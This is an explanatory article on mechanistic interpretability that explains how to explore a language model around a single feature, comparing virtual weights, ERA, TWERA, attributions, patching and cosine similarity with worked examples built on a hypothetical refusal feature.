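# Exploring a neural network around one feature: upstream causes, downstream effects and the choice of depth

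## What it means to look at a network around one feature

Feature-centred exploration studies a neural network by starting from one feature, a direction or unit inside the network that responds to a describable property of the input. A researcher traces which parts of the network affect the feature and which parts it affects, up to a fixed number of steps each way. The practice belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to describe the computations of trained networks in terms people can follow. Most recent work concerns language models.

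Suppose a researcher wants to know why a chat model refuses some requests. She finds a feature in the model that fires when a user asks for help with something harmful, such as growing a dangerous bacterium at home, and stays at zero on ordinary text. Reading the passages that activate it shows her when it fires, but not what inside the model causes it to fire or what effect it then has. It might push the model towards a refusal, or it might feed only into features for crime reporting, in which case it would play no part in the refusal, even if its label were accurate.

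Suppose a researcher opens a tool for exploring a network around one feature and puts the feature she is studying at the centre of the screen. At depth one, the screen shows only the features directly connected to it. Upstream features, on the left, come earlier in the computation and raise or lower the centre feature's input. Here they represent names of pathogens, medical danger, and questions that begin with "how do I". Downstream features, on the right, take part of their input from the centre feature. One relates to the wording of an apology. Another, for numbered instructions, is connected by a line of a different colour because the centre feature's effect on it is negative. Thicker lines mean stronger connections, and clicking any box shows the passages its label is based on.

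At depth two, the tool repeats the same step from the boxes at either edge. The pathogen feature's sources include a feature for the word "anthrax", which also feeds the medical danger feature. The two reasons for the centre feature to fire, which looked separate at depth one, therefore trace back to a single word. Downstream, the apology feature feeds features that make the tokens "I" and "can't" more likely as the next output.

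The labels in this example are made up, but published research addresses the same kinds of questions. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models*, for instance, examines which refusal-related features feed into which others. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* reports that the most influential feature for a prompt about hugging was one for sexual content.

A step is one direct connection between two features, and depth is the largest number of steps from the centre feature that the view includes. The centre feature's neighbourhood is the feature itself plus the features and connections kept within that depth.

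### Layers, heads and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position, the model keeps a long vector of numbers called the residual stream. The stream starts as the token's embedding, a vector the model learned for that token, and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in.

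Each layer adds to the residual stream rather than replacing it, so layer 20 can still read what layer 3 wrote. A feature in layer 3 can therefore act directly on a feature in layer 20, with no feature in between, and a single step in a neighbourhood may span many layers.

In a standard transformer, the architecture behind these models, each layer has two parts. One is a set of attention heads, which carry information between token positions. For each position, a head computes an attention pattern, a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones. It then transforms the information at those positions and brings in a mixture of it, in proportion to the weights. A head therefore determines both where to read and what content to move. Most tools for tracing features handle the content but take the attention pattern as given.

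The other part is the feed-forward block, or MLP, which processes each position separately. Each of its many neurons takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes it through a nonlinear function (a common one turns negative values into zero) and writes the result back to the stream along its own direction.

### Why single neurons make poor units

The idea of tracing connections between meaningful parts predates the present tools. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues, studying image classifiers, defined a circuit as a subgraph of the network, made up of a set of features and the weighted edges between them. Their features were mostly single neurons. In one of their examples, a neuron that detects cars gets its input from neurons that detect windows, car bodies and wheels, with the windows positioned above the wheels.

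Neurons are often poor units of analysis, though, especially in language models. Many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it spreads the concepts across overlapping sets of neurons.

An example with three concepts and two neurons shows how this can work. The two neurons' activations are the axes of a plane, and each concept is an arrow of length one in that plane, with 120 degrees between any two arrows. Projecting the current activation onto a concept's arrow gives the reading for that concept. If only the first concept is present, it reads 1 and the others each read −0.5, and a function that sets negative values to zero removes these false readings. If two concepts are present at once, each of them reads only 0.5, so the scheme works as long as concepts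 seldom occur together. But a single neuron is only one axis of the plane, and at least two of the three concepts change its activation.

Researchers use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to try to recover the directions that add up to a model's activations. An SAE is a small network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features, drawn from a dictionary that usually has far more entries than the activation has dimensions. Training it to use few features at a time tends to produce features that people can name.

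However, an SAE describes a state of the network without explaining how the network reached it. All the neurons of an MLP lie between an SAE feature before that MLP and one after it, and their nonlinear functions make the earlier feature's effect depend on everything else in the input. Transcoders avoid this difficulty. A transcoder is also a small network of sparse features, but it is trained to compute the MLP's output from the MLP's input. Its features replace the MLP's neurons, so the path from one transcoder feature to the next no longer passes through neurons.

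Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reads from the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Models often strengthen the same piece of information over successive layers. A CLT can represent this as one feature, whereas a set of per-layer transcoders would need a chain of near-copies.

The dictionaries can be very large. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained CLTs with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from the AI developer Anthropic. Only a few features are active on any one token, with an average of 88 in the largest CLT for the 18-layer model and 235 in the largest one for Haiku. The researchers named the features partly by hand because they generally found human labels more reliable than automatic ones.

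CLTs take a lot of compute to train, and the simpler per-layer transcoders are still widely used. In tests on GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs generally did better than per-layer transcoders with the same number of parameters, but that the per-layer results were not dramatically worse.

### A copy of the model built from features

Once every MLP in a model has a transcoder, a researcher can replace the MLPs with the transcoders' features. The resulting "replacement model" keeps the original attention heads, but the MLPs' computation now happens in features that people can hopefully interpret.

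The replacement model only roughly copies the original. With their largest CLT for the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues found that the two models had the same most likely next token on half of the test prompts. The test left out easy cases by using only prompts that the original completes correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. Even so, agreement on half the prompts is weak evidence for claims about the original. Small errors in early layers change the inputs to later layers, which makes the errors grow.

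The researchers can correct the replacement model for a single prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record what it does, then build a local replacement model that differs from the general one in two ways. First, they add back the error at each layer and position, which is the difference between the MLP's actual output and the features' reconstruction of it. Second, they freeze the attention patterns, and the scaling factors used to normalise the stream before each block, at their values from the original run. With these corrections, every activation and output matches the original exactly on that prompt.

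Freezing also turns each feature's input (before its activation function) into a sum of contributions from earlier features, the token embeddings and the added errors. Each contribution can be drawn as one line in a diagram. The errors appear as error nodes, which have lines going out but none coming in.

The corrections force the exact match, so it does not show that the local replacement model and the real model compute the answer in the same way. A difference between them appears only when someone changes something, such as by switching off an upstream feature. Suppose one number in an MLP's output is 2.0 and the features add up to only 1.7. The local replacement model adds a constant 0.3 to reach 2.0. If an upstream feature is then switched off, the features' sum might fall to 1.1, and the local model would give 1.4. The real MLP, given the same changed input, might produce 0.9, because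 nothing holds the missing part at 0.3. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a curve at one point and drifts away from it further out.

### Starting from a feature, from an output or from likeness

A neighbourhood is easy to mistake for two other kinds of picture that use the same features.

Ameisen and colleagues built their local replacement model for making attribution graphs. To make one, a researcher picks a prompt and an output token, and an algorithm works back from that token to find the features that contributed to it, directly or through other features. In *Circuit-Tracer*, the paper on an open-source library for making these graphs, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues accordingly describe a feature circuit in terms of the features causally responsible for a given output.

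Lindsey and colleagues give an example from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. For the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", the graph shows features for Texas, which lead to features that promote the answer "Austin". It also shows shortcut paths from Dallas to Austin that don't pass through Texas. The graph accounts for one answer to one prompt, and Lindsey and colleagues treat it as a source of hypotheses for further experiments.

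A feature-centred view shows what activates a chosen feature and what that feature affects downstream. It need not involve an output token, and it can draw on many prompts or on none. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes a feature in layer 20 that fires on variants of the word "all". The paper compares two versions of the feature's upstream connections, one computed from the model's weights alone and one taken from a graph for the prompt "The team completed all". Two strong connections, from a feature in layer 18 and one in layer 16, appear in both. The prompt's graph also has connections that depend on the preceding words.

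The same case shows what a second step can add. Depth one mainly shows that the layer-18 feature drives the layer-20 feature. Depth two shows that the layer-18 feature gets its input overwhelmingly from the embedding of the token itself. So the layer-18 feature detects the word, and the layer-20 feature fires in response. This is one fairly simple feature, and we shouldn't expect weights and prompts to agree this cleanly everywhere.

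The other picture easily confused with a feature-centred view is the similarity map. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lays out the SAE features of Gemma-2-2B, about 65,000 for each layer, so that similar features lie close together. One of its displays is a graph in which each node is a small cluster of similar features and an edge means that two clusters have members in common. A search for "fox" brings up features for Fox News, with "wolf" as the nearest neighbour. These features cannot act on one another, because each map covers a single layer and features in the same layer are not connected. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) presents a newer tool that arranges features by how similar their written explanations are, at several levels of detail. Both works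 use "neighbourhood" to mean closeness of meaning, whereas in a feature-centred view a neighbour is any feature with a connection to the centre feature, whatever it is about.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a set of preliminary notes, describes two features that seem alike but have different downstream effects. Both fire on the word "green", promote green-related tokens, and are active when a user asks for the colour of grass. They would presumably sit side by side on a similarity map, but their immediate downstream features have little in common. One feeds features for colour codes in web pages, and the other feeds features for naming colours, including one for saying the word "green". When the researchers inhibited the colour-naming feature, the model's answer changed from green to red. Inhibiting the colour-code feature did not change that answer, but it did change the answer to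 a question about the hex value of green.

A graph traced back from the answer "green" would probably rank the colour-code feature low or drop it, which would be right for explaining that answer. But the feature's absence would not show a researcher what it is for. Here one step downstream was enough to tell the two apart. The notes are meant to be read like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting, and the pair was chosen as an example because it works well.

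### Why the view has to stop somewhere

The whole graph is too large for a person to read. Roughly a hundred features are active at every token position, and each can connect to any later feature, so even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues therefore prune their graphs, keeping the nodes and edges that most influence the output. The pruned graphs often still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

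Harder pruning makes a graph easier to read but less complete. For one prompt that asks for an acronym, the researchers report graphs at several pruning settings, each with a completeness score that measures how much of the input to the important nodes the graph accounts for. A graph of 236 nodes scored 0.87, the default setting's graph of 55 nodes scored 0.70, and a graph of 27 nodes scored 0.58. The 27-node graph fits on a screen, but it omits a good deal of what went into the answer.

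Showing only what surrounds one feature is another way to make a graph small enough to read. Eidt and Feldhus (2026), in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, built a web application that offers both a full circuit graph and a "Subnetwork Explorer", which isolates the pathways into and out of a chosen feature. They tested it with 18 computer science undergraduates, most of whom had little or moderate experience of language models. The students were often overwhelmed by the full graph and consistently praised the explorer as very clear. The sample is small, and the graphs came from a modest CLT with 512 features per layer, so students would presumably have found the full graph of a larger dictionary even more overwhelming. Their praise for the explorer's clarity is also not evidence that it showed the right pathways.

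The number of steps between a feature and the centre is only a rough guide to whether the feature should be kept. A feature one step away may contribute almost nothing, while one three steps away may be the reason the centre feature fired at all. A tool that selected features by distance alone would keep the weak connection and drop the strong one, so it also needs to measure the strength of each connection.

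## How the connection between two features is measured

Researchers measure the strength of a connection between two features in four main ways: from the model's weights alone, from its activity on one prompt, by changing one feature and recording the other, or from how similar the two features' directions are. These methods can give very different answers for the same pair, so a thick line between two features in a tool is hard to interpret without knowing how the tool calculated its thickness.

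A made-up pair of features makes the differences easier to see. In the refusal example, a feature for the names of pathogens fed the centre feature, which fires on harmful requests. Suppose both belong to a cross-layer transcoder, and the pathogen feature reads the residual stream at layer 5 while the harmful-request feature reads it at layer 7. Suppose also that the stream holds only three numbers at each token position instead of the usual hundreds or thousands.

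### What one feature writes and another reads

Every transcoder feature has an input vector and an output vector. The feature's input at a token position is the inner product of its input vector with the residual stream, computed by multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. The feature's activation equals this input if the input is above the feature's threshold, and is zero otherwise. An active feature adds its output vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream.

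The virtual weight between two features is the inner product of the source's output vector with the target's input vector. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder has a separate output vector for each layer it writes to, so the formula first adds up the ones that reach the stream before the target reads it:

$$V_{st} = \Big(\sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} d_s^{\,\ell}\Big) \cdot e_t$$

Here $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the source's output vector for layer $\ell$, $e_t$ is the target's input vector, and $\ell_s$ and $\ell_t$ are the layers where the two features read their input.

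Suppose the pathogen feature writes (1, 0, 0.5) at layer 5 and (0.5, 1, 0) at layer 6. Anything it writes at layer 7 or later comes too late to affect the harmful-request feature. The two vectors sum to (1.5, 1, 0.5). If the harmful-request feature's input vector is (0.4, 0.2, −0.4), the virtual weight is 0.6 + 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6. Each unit of activation in the pathogen feature therefore raises the harmful-request feature's input by 0.6. A negative virtual weight would lower it.

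Calculating the virtual weight between two features requires no prompt, and a computer can compare one centre feature with millions of others in a single matrix multiplication. Ameisen and colleagues distinguish three routes from a source feature to a target: directly through the residual stream, through attention heads that carry the source's output, or through other features in between. The virtual weight covers only the direct route, which connects features at the same token position. If "anthrax" comes early in a question and the refusal features fire at the end, attention heads have to carry the information across, and the virtual weight does not include that step.

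### Contributions on one prompt

An attribution measures how much the source adds to the target's input on a particular prompt. It is the source's activation multiplied by a weight:

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

The weight $w$ sums the direct route and the routes through attention heads. It excludes routes through other features, which have their own edges. It comes from the local replacement model of Ameisen and colleagues, which freezes attention patterns and normalising factors so that each route multiplies the signal by constants. A route through a head, for example, multiplies it by the head's attention weight and by the fixed matrix that transforms the content the head moves. If the attention patterns were not frozen, a stronger pathogen feature might also change where a head attends, and the feature's contribution would no longer be a fixed number times its activation.

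Suppose the pathogen feature has an activation of 2, the harmful-request feature is active at the same position, and the normalising factor is 1. The direct route contributes the virtual weight, 0.6. One attention head also copies part of the pathogen feature's output back into the stream at that position. After the head's transformation, this copy matches the harmful-request feature's input vector with a strength of 0.8, and the head's attention weight is 0.25, so this route adds 0.2. The total weight is 0.8 and the attribution is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. If the head's attention weight were 0.75 on another prompt, the total weight would be 1.2, even though the model's parameters are the same.

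The attributions into a feature add up to its input because the stream it reads is itself a sum of embeddings, feature outputs and errors, which the frozen attention heads only mix in fixed proportions. Taking the inner product of the whole sum with the target's input vector gives one number for each source:

$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s\to t}$$

Here $h_t$ is the target's input before its activation function. If the transcoder has bias terms, they are added to the sum as constants. If the other contributions in the example are −0.5 from a feature for scientific writing, 0.3 from the token's embedding and 0.4 from an error node, the harmful-request feature's input is 1.6 − 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.8. With a threshold of 0.5, the feature fires with an activation of 1.8.

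To compute these numbers, the researchers run a backward pass from the target's input vector, the same kind of calculation that training uses to find gradients. One pass gives the edges into one target from every earlier source, so the computation needed for a full graph grows in proportion to the number of active features. Freezing the patterns has a drawback, which a later section discusses.

An attribution of 1.6 out of 1.8 means that the pathogen feature supplied most of the input on this run. It does not show what would have happened without that feature, which a researcher may want to know.

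### Changing the source and running the model again

The most direct way to find out is an experiment. The researcher changes the source, often by setting it to zero, runs the model again and records how far the target moves:

$$M_{s\to t} = a_t^{\text{original}} - a_t^{\text{source changed}}$$

If the pathogen feature drops from 2 to 1 and every other contribution stays the same, the harmful-request feature's input falls by 0.8, from 1.8 to 1.0, which is half the attribution of 1.6. If the pathogen feature drops to zero, the input falls to 0.2, which is below the threshold, so the harmful-request feature switches off. Its activation then falls by 1.8, which is more than the attribution.

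The other contributions may also change. Suppose the feature for scientific writing sits in layer 6 and was active only because the pathogen feature had raised its input. Removing the pathogen feature then removes the −0.5 as well. The harmful-request feature's input becomes 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 and it keeps firing, so the measured effect is 1.8 − 0.7 = 1.1. All of these figures are correct for the same pair of features on the same prompt. They differ because each depends on how large the change was and which other parts of the model could respond to it.

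Measuring an effect therefore requires a rule for which parts of the network may respond to the change. Ameisen and colleagues mostly use a procedure called constrained patching. They choose a range of layers, work out the MLP outputs that follow directly from changing the source feature, and hold the MLPs in that range at those values, so features inside the range cannot pass on any reaction. Layers after the range respond normally, except that the attention patterns stay frozen. Iterative patching instead recalculates the features inside the range and so captures their reactions, but it has to encode and decode the features repeatedly, and errors can build up.

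With the attention patterns frozen, a source's direct effect on a target's input follows from fixed arithmetic, so an experiment whose patched range ends at the target's own layer is bound to confirm the direct edge. Ameisen and colleagues point this out and say that the real test is whether the knock-on effects on later features and on the output match the graph.

Thresholds cause a further difference between attributions and measured effects, because an attribution graph contains only the features that were active on the original run. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied this in SAEs with a TopK rule. At each position, such an SAE scores every feature, keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring ones and sets the rest to zero. Suppose the lowest score kept is 1.00 and another feature scores 0.98. An upstream change that raises only the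 second feature's score, by 0.05, would take its activation from 0 to 1.03. A graph restricted to the originally active features would predict no change in that feature.

On five public pairs of SAEs for adjacent layers of small Pythia models, zeroing one feature changed which features the next SAE selected in 74 to 89 per cent of cases. When the selection changed, the features that entered or left it accounted for, on average, 73 to 84 per cent of the squared size of the total change. Reducing a feature by a tenth changed the selection in only 19 to 25 per cent of cases. On one pair, reselecting the graph's features after the predicted change cut the graph's median error from 0.739 to 0.121, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1.

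Much of this comes from the TopK rule. Li also tested a pair of SAEs that keep every feature with a positive score. Zeroing a feature still pushed some other feature across zero in 69 per cent of cases, but these crossings made up only 5 per cent of the change, because activations change smoothly near zero. The transcoders of Ameisen and colleagues fall between the two designs. Each feature has its own threshold, so whether it is active does not depend on the other features' scores, but its activation still jumps when its input crosses the threshold.

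Measuring effects directly requires a new run of the model for each change. One run shows how a change in the centre feature affects everything downstream, but finding its upstream causes requires a separate run for each candidate. Shortcuts that avoid these runs are not always faster. Li found that, on very small models, rerunning the model was faster than using the corrected graph at the numbers of interventions timed. The graph took 3.5 times as long on a graphics processor, though reruns take more computation on large models.

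### Strong weights between features that never fire together

Virtual weights require none of these runs, which makes them attractive for exploring a large dictionary. But two features can have a large virtual weight between them and never be active at the same time. A positive weight between such features contributes nothing to the target's activation. Researchers call such a connection an interference weight.

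Interference weights are a consequence of superposition. There are more features than dimensions in the residual stream, so the features' vectors cannot all be at right angles, and most pairs have some overlap. This affects even the largest weights, because some overlaps can be large by chance. Two random directions in a 1,024-dimensional space typically have an inner product of around 0.03 in size, but if we compare one direction with ten million others, a few of the inner products will reach about 0.16. Real features are not random directions, and training should discourage the most damaging overlaps. Still, when a tool sorts millions of weights and shows the top twenty, some of them may be accidental matches.

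In their 18-layer model, for example, Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest virtual weights for a feature that promotes the names of games. A few of the connected features made sense, including one for ultimate frisbee and another that promotes game names. Many of the others were hard to interpret or had no clear relation to games.

To see whether this was common, the researchers sampled 1,000 features, spread evenly across the same model's layers, from those that were active on addition problems and appeared in the pruned attribution graphs. They calculated all the virtual weights into and out of these features, and counted a weight as unused if its two features were never active together on about 150 million tokens of the transcoder's training data. Most weights were small, and the smallest were very often unused. But a significant proportion were unused even among positive weights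 beyond the 99.9999th percentile, roughly the largest one in a million.

This evidence is stronger when the features fire often. At the sparsity of the largest transcoder for that model, a typical feature would fire around 1,300 times in 150 million tokens. If a source fires that often and the target is never active with it, a large positive weight between them probably has very little effect. If a feature fires only once or twice in the sample, the absence of a match is very weak evidence. The researchers therefore treat the result as suggestive, since the sample may have missed the tokens where a weight matters.

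Negative weights are harder to judge. Suppose a feature for fiction writing strongly suppresses the harmful-request feature, so that a villain's dialogue doesn't trigger a refusal. If the suppression always works, the two features will never be active together. The check would count the weight as unused, even though it kept the harmful-request feature inactive. Large negative weights did stand out as unused in the results, but we would expect this with or without interference.

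For *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a single-layer transformer small enough that they could measure how individual virtual weights affect its predictions. The largest virtual weight along the direct route from the token "IN" to the output promotes the token "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse, but the harm is limited because other routes outweigh it.

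Turner and colleagues count a weight as interference if it is irrelevant or harmful, a somewhat wider definition than one based on features that never fire together. They scored each weight by how much it shifts the model's output probabilities on real text. Removing the 70 per cent of weights with the lowest scores increased the model's loss (its average prediction error) by only about 0.01 from 3.38. Choosing which weights to remove by size alone worked far worse.

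Large weights were not always misleading. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest virtual weights pointed to sensible continuations, and sorting them by their effect hardly changed the list. The network was also still complex without the interference. In a random sample of weights, 47.6 per cent improved the model's predictions on average, and the expanded model has about 331 million weights. The result shows that interference exists in a trained transformer, but it does not measure how common interference is in the connections a feature-centred view displays, because the model has only one layer and so has no connections from one MLP feature to another.

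### Correcting virtual weights with activation statistics

Looking only at features that are active on a narrow task can reduce interference. Ameisen and colleagues did this with all 10,000 prompts for the sum of two numbers from 0 to 99. They kept the features active on at least ten prompts, and most of the remaining connections were interpretable. This works for arithmetic, where a researcher can list every case, but few concepts have such a clear boundary.

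The other way is to multiply each virtual weight by a statistic of how the two features behave on ordinary text. When the source has activation $a_s$, it adds $a_s V_{st}$ to the target's input through the direct route. To find out how much this matters in general, we can average the contribution over many tokens and count it only where the target is active. The virtual weight is the same on every token, so it can move outside the average:

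$$\text{ERA}_{st} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_t > 0)\, a_s V_{st}\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_t > 0)\, a_s\big]\, V_{st}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tokens, and $\mathbf{1}(a_t>0)$ equals 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. This quantity is called the expected residual attribution (ERA). Computing it takes one pass through the data to collect the statistics, then one multiplication for each pair of features.

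ERA treats a token where the target barely fires like one where it fires strongly. Small activations often respond to several unrelated things, so Ameisen and colleagues prefer to give each token a weight equal to the target's activation. Dividing by the target's average activation turns the result into a weighted average:

$$\text{TWERA}_{st} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\, a_s\, V_{st}]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\, a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{st}$$

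This is called target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA). To see how both corrections work, suppose the harmful-request feature has four possible sources and is active on two of ten tokens, with activations of 4 and 1.

| Source feature | Virtual weight | Source's activation on the two tokens | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen names | 0.6 | 2 and 6 | 0.48 | 1.68 |
| Football scores | 3.0 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
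| User is asking a question | 0.05 | 60 and 60 | 0.60 | 3.00 |
| Fiction writing | −2.0 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the pathogen feature, ERA is (2 + 6)/10 × 0.6 = 0.48. The average product of the two activations is (4 × 2 + 1 × 6)/10 = 1.4 and the target's average activation is 0.5, so TWERA is 1.4/0.5 × 0.6 = 1.68. The football feature has by far the largest virtual weight, but it is never active with the target, so both corrections rightly remove it.

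The question feature has a tiny virtual weight but is at the top of the list because its activation is so large. Ameisen and colleagues saw the same pattern in their model, where many connections with extremely small virtual weights had strong TWERA values. Besides removing interference, TWERA can completely change which connections look important, because it takes activation statistics into account.

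This isn't always an error, since the question feature does add 60 × 0.05 = 3 to the target's input on both tokens. But if it is equally active on the other eight tokens, it adds 3 everywhere and can't explain why the harmful-request feature fires on some tokens but not on others. Neither correction compares tokens where the target is on with tokens where it is off, because both ignore the latter.

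The same omission makes ERA and TWERA miss inhibition that keeps the target feature off. Suppose the fiction feature has an activation of 3 on one of the other eight tokens, where the remaining inputs to the harmful-request feature add up to 4. The fiction feature contributes −6, which brings the total to −2, so the harmful-request feature stays off. Both scores are zero despite this large effect, the same as for the irrelevant football feature. A weaker inhibitor that reduced the harmful-request feature's activation without switching it off would get a negative score.

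Turner and colleagues handle this by calculating what the target would have done without the connection:

$$\Delta a_t = a_t - f(h_t - a_s V_{st})$$

Here $f$ is the target's activation function, which sets inputs below the threshold to zero. For the fiction feature, the formula gives 0 − f(−2 + 6) = −4, which correctly shows that the connection prevented an activation of 4. But the virtual weight can no longer be factored out of the average, so the calculation has to use the individual tokens where the source is active.

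Inhibition did matter in their small model. One of its features fires on line breaks in lists of code declarations. The largest positive direct weights into this feature come from token positions, but position information also arrives through attention and nearly cancels that contribution, so the feature depends on position less than the direct weights suggest. The most useful weights were negative ones from other whitespace tokens. The feature receives similar information on line breaks and on other whitespace, and the negative weights stop it from firing on the other whitespace.

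For the game-name feature, sorting by TWERA kept the sensible connections from the original list, dropped many unrelated ones and brought up others that made sense. This is only one example, and the researchers judged it by eye. Like the virtual weight, both corrections cover only the direct route, so they miss connections that depend on attention heads.

### Matching features by direction

A researcher who has only SAEs can compare the features of different layers by the direction of their output vectors. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors and ignores their length:

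$$\cos(d_s, d_t) = \frac{d_s \cdot d_t}{\lVert d_s \rVert\, \lVert d_t \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Two features that write the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine similarity of 24/25 = 0.96, so they probably represent much the same thing.

In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used this measure to trace features backwards through Gemma 2 2B. For a feature in the stream after a given layer, they found the most similar features in the stream before that layer, in the MLP's output and in the attention output. If only the earlier stream contains a close match, the feature probably passed through the layer unchanged. If only the MLP or the attention output contains one, the layer may have created it. They repeated this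 layer by layer to build longer chains.

They also tested whether the later feature causally depended on its match by switching off the match and checking whether the later feature switched off too. Similarity can indicate such dependence, since the test succeeded much more often with the closest match than with one picked at random from the five closest. For matches in the MLP and attention outputs, the two choices did about equally well.

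Cosine similarity can also miss real dependence, because it compares what both features write, while a virtual weight compares what the source writes with what the target reads. If the harmful-request feature's output vector is (−1, 1, 1), its cosine similarity with the pathogen feature's combined output of (1.5, 1, 0.5) is zero, even though the virtual weight between them is 0.6. We should expect such cases, since there is no reason for a feature that turns one kind of information into another to write in the direction it reads from.

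In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens between layers 7 and 8 of Pythia-160M. Using 20 million tokens, they found 262,735 candidate combinations of three features: one in the stream before layer 8, one in the layer's MLP output, and a target in the stream after the layer. They removed the MLP feature's contribution wherever both it and the earlier stream feature were active, and counted the effect as strong if the target changed by at least two of its own standard deviations.

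The test found 38,125 strong effects. In 88.0 per cent of them, neither the earlier stream feature nor the MLP feature had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with the target. Matching with a threshold of 0.4 would still have missed 62.1 per cent, so the lack of a close match was poor evidence against a connection in this model. A close match was still good evidence for one, since 70.2 per cent of the combinations whose MLP feature reached 0.7 with the target had a strong effect.

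The exact percentage needs some caution because the experiment removed only the MLP feature, so the same effect on a target can count several times if that feature appears with several stream features. A partial check on Gemma-3-4B also gave a weaker result. Droste and colleagues tested the 30,000 highest-ranked of 231,198 candidates, and 53.6 per cent of the strong effects had both similarities below 0.7. At a threshold of 0.4, the share fell to 18.9 per cent. These 30,000 are not a representative sample, because the ranking favours combinations in which the two sources predict more together than separately. Similarity between the MLP feature and the target recovered many of the strongest effects in Gemma, so the failure rate depends on the model and its SAEs.

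The number of matches also varies a great deal. Laptev and colleagues cite earlier work that found most features in the residual stream to be relatively unchanged from layer to layer. But Kendiukhov's *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) found that only 2 to 3 per cent of features in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells, matched one in the adjacent layer. Of about 4,600 features in the first layer, 114 had a match in the next layer and 10 had a match eight layers later. Only 3.7 per cent of the features that persisted for at least four layers corresponded to known biology, compared with 59.6 per cent of those that disappeared sooner.

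A neighbourhood built by matching would be nearly empty for most Geneformer features, but the model may still pass their information from layer to layer. Matching can miss this because separately trained SAEs can divide the same activations into different features, and because a layer can use a feature to compute something that points in another direction.

### The measures side by side

The table compares the four measures and the two corrected versions of the virtual weight. The compute figures do not include training the features.

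| Measure | What a strong connection means | Depends on the prompt? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual weight | The source writes in a direction the target reads, whether or not they are ever active together | No | One inner product per pair, with no model runs |
| ERA | On average, the source adds a lot to the target's input through the direct route while the target is active | Not on a single prompt, but on the text used for the statistics | One pass over a large sample of text, then one multiplication per pair |
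| TWERA | The same, with more weight on tokens where the target fires strongly | As for ERA | As for ERA |
| Attribution | The source adds a lot to the target's input on this prompt, with attention patterns and normalisation frozen | Yes | One run of the model, then one backward pass per target |
| Measured effect | Changing the source changes the target's activation | Yes, and on the size of the change and what else may respond | One new run per change, which covers all later targets |
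| Cosine similarity | Both features write in similar directions | No | One inner product per pair, with no model runs |

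## How the neighbourhood is built outward from the chosen feature

With a measure of connection strength, a tool can rank everything that feeds a feature or takes input from it. To build a neighbourhood, it repeats this ranking at every feature it keeps:

1. Choose the centre feature. If the connections depend on the input, as attributions do, also choose a prompt and a token position where the feature is active.
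2. Compute the centre feature's connections to the earlier features that can affect it and to the later features it can affect.
3. Keep the strongest connections on each side and drop the rest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 from each newly kept feature, looking only further upstream from an upstream feature and only further downstream from a downstream one.
5. Stop when the number of rounds equals the chosen depth.
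6. Merge duplicates, so that a feature reached by several routes appears once, with all its connections.

The restriction in step 4 keeps out features that neither affect the centre nor are affected by it. In the refusal example, the pathogen feature might also feed a feature for hospitals. The hospital feature would be two connections away from the harmful-request feature, but neither would affect the other.

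Even with this restriction, the view grows quickly. If a tool keeps ten connections per feature, it can show as many as 20 features around the centre at depth one, 220 at depth two and 2,220 at depth three. Merging reduces these numbers because different routes often lead to the same feature.

In the worked example from the last section, the pathogen feature feeds the harmful-request feature both directly and through the scientific-writing feature, so an upstream search finds the pathogen feature twice. The merged view shows it as one box with two outgoing lines.

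Near-copies are harder to merge. In a prompt about a made-up "National Digital Analytics Group", Ameisen and colleagues found three features that respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. All three fed the same later features, because only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym. The researchers grouped such features by hand because none of the automatic clustering methods they tried covered all the groupings they needed.

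### Why upstream and downstream differ

One backward pass gives all the contributions to the centre feature's input. Their total is known, so a researcher can check how much a view leaves out. In the worked example, a view that shows only the pathogen feature's 1.6 and the scientific-writing feature's −0.5 accounts for 1.1 of the 1.8 total, and the remaining 0.7 comes from contributions it doesn't show.

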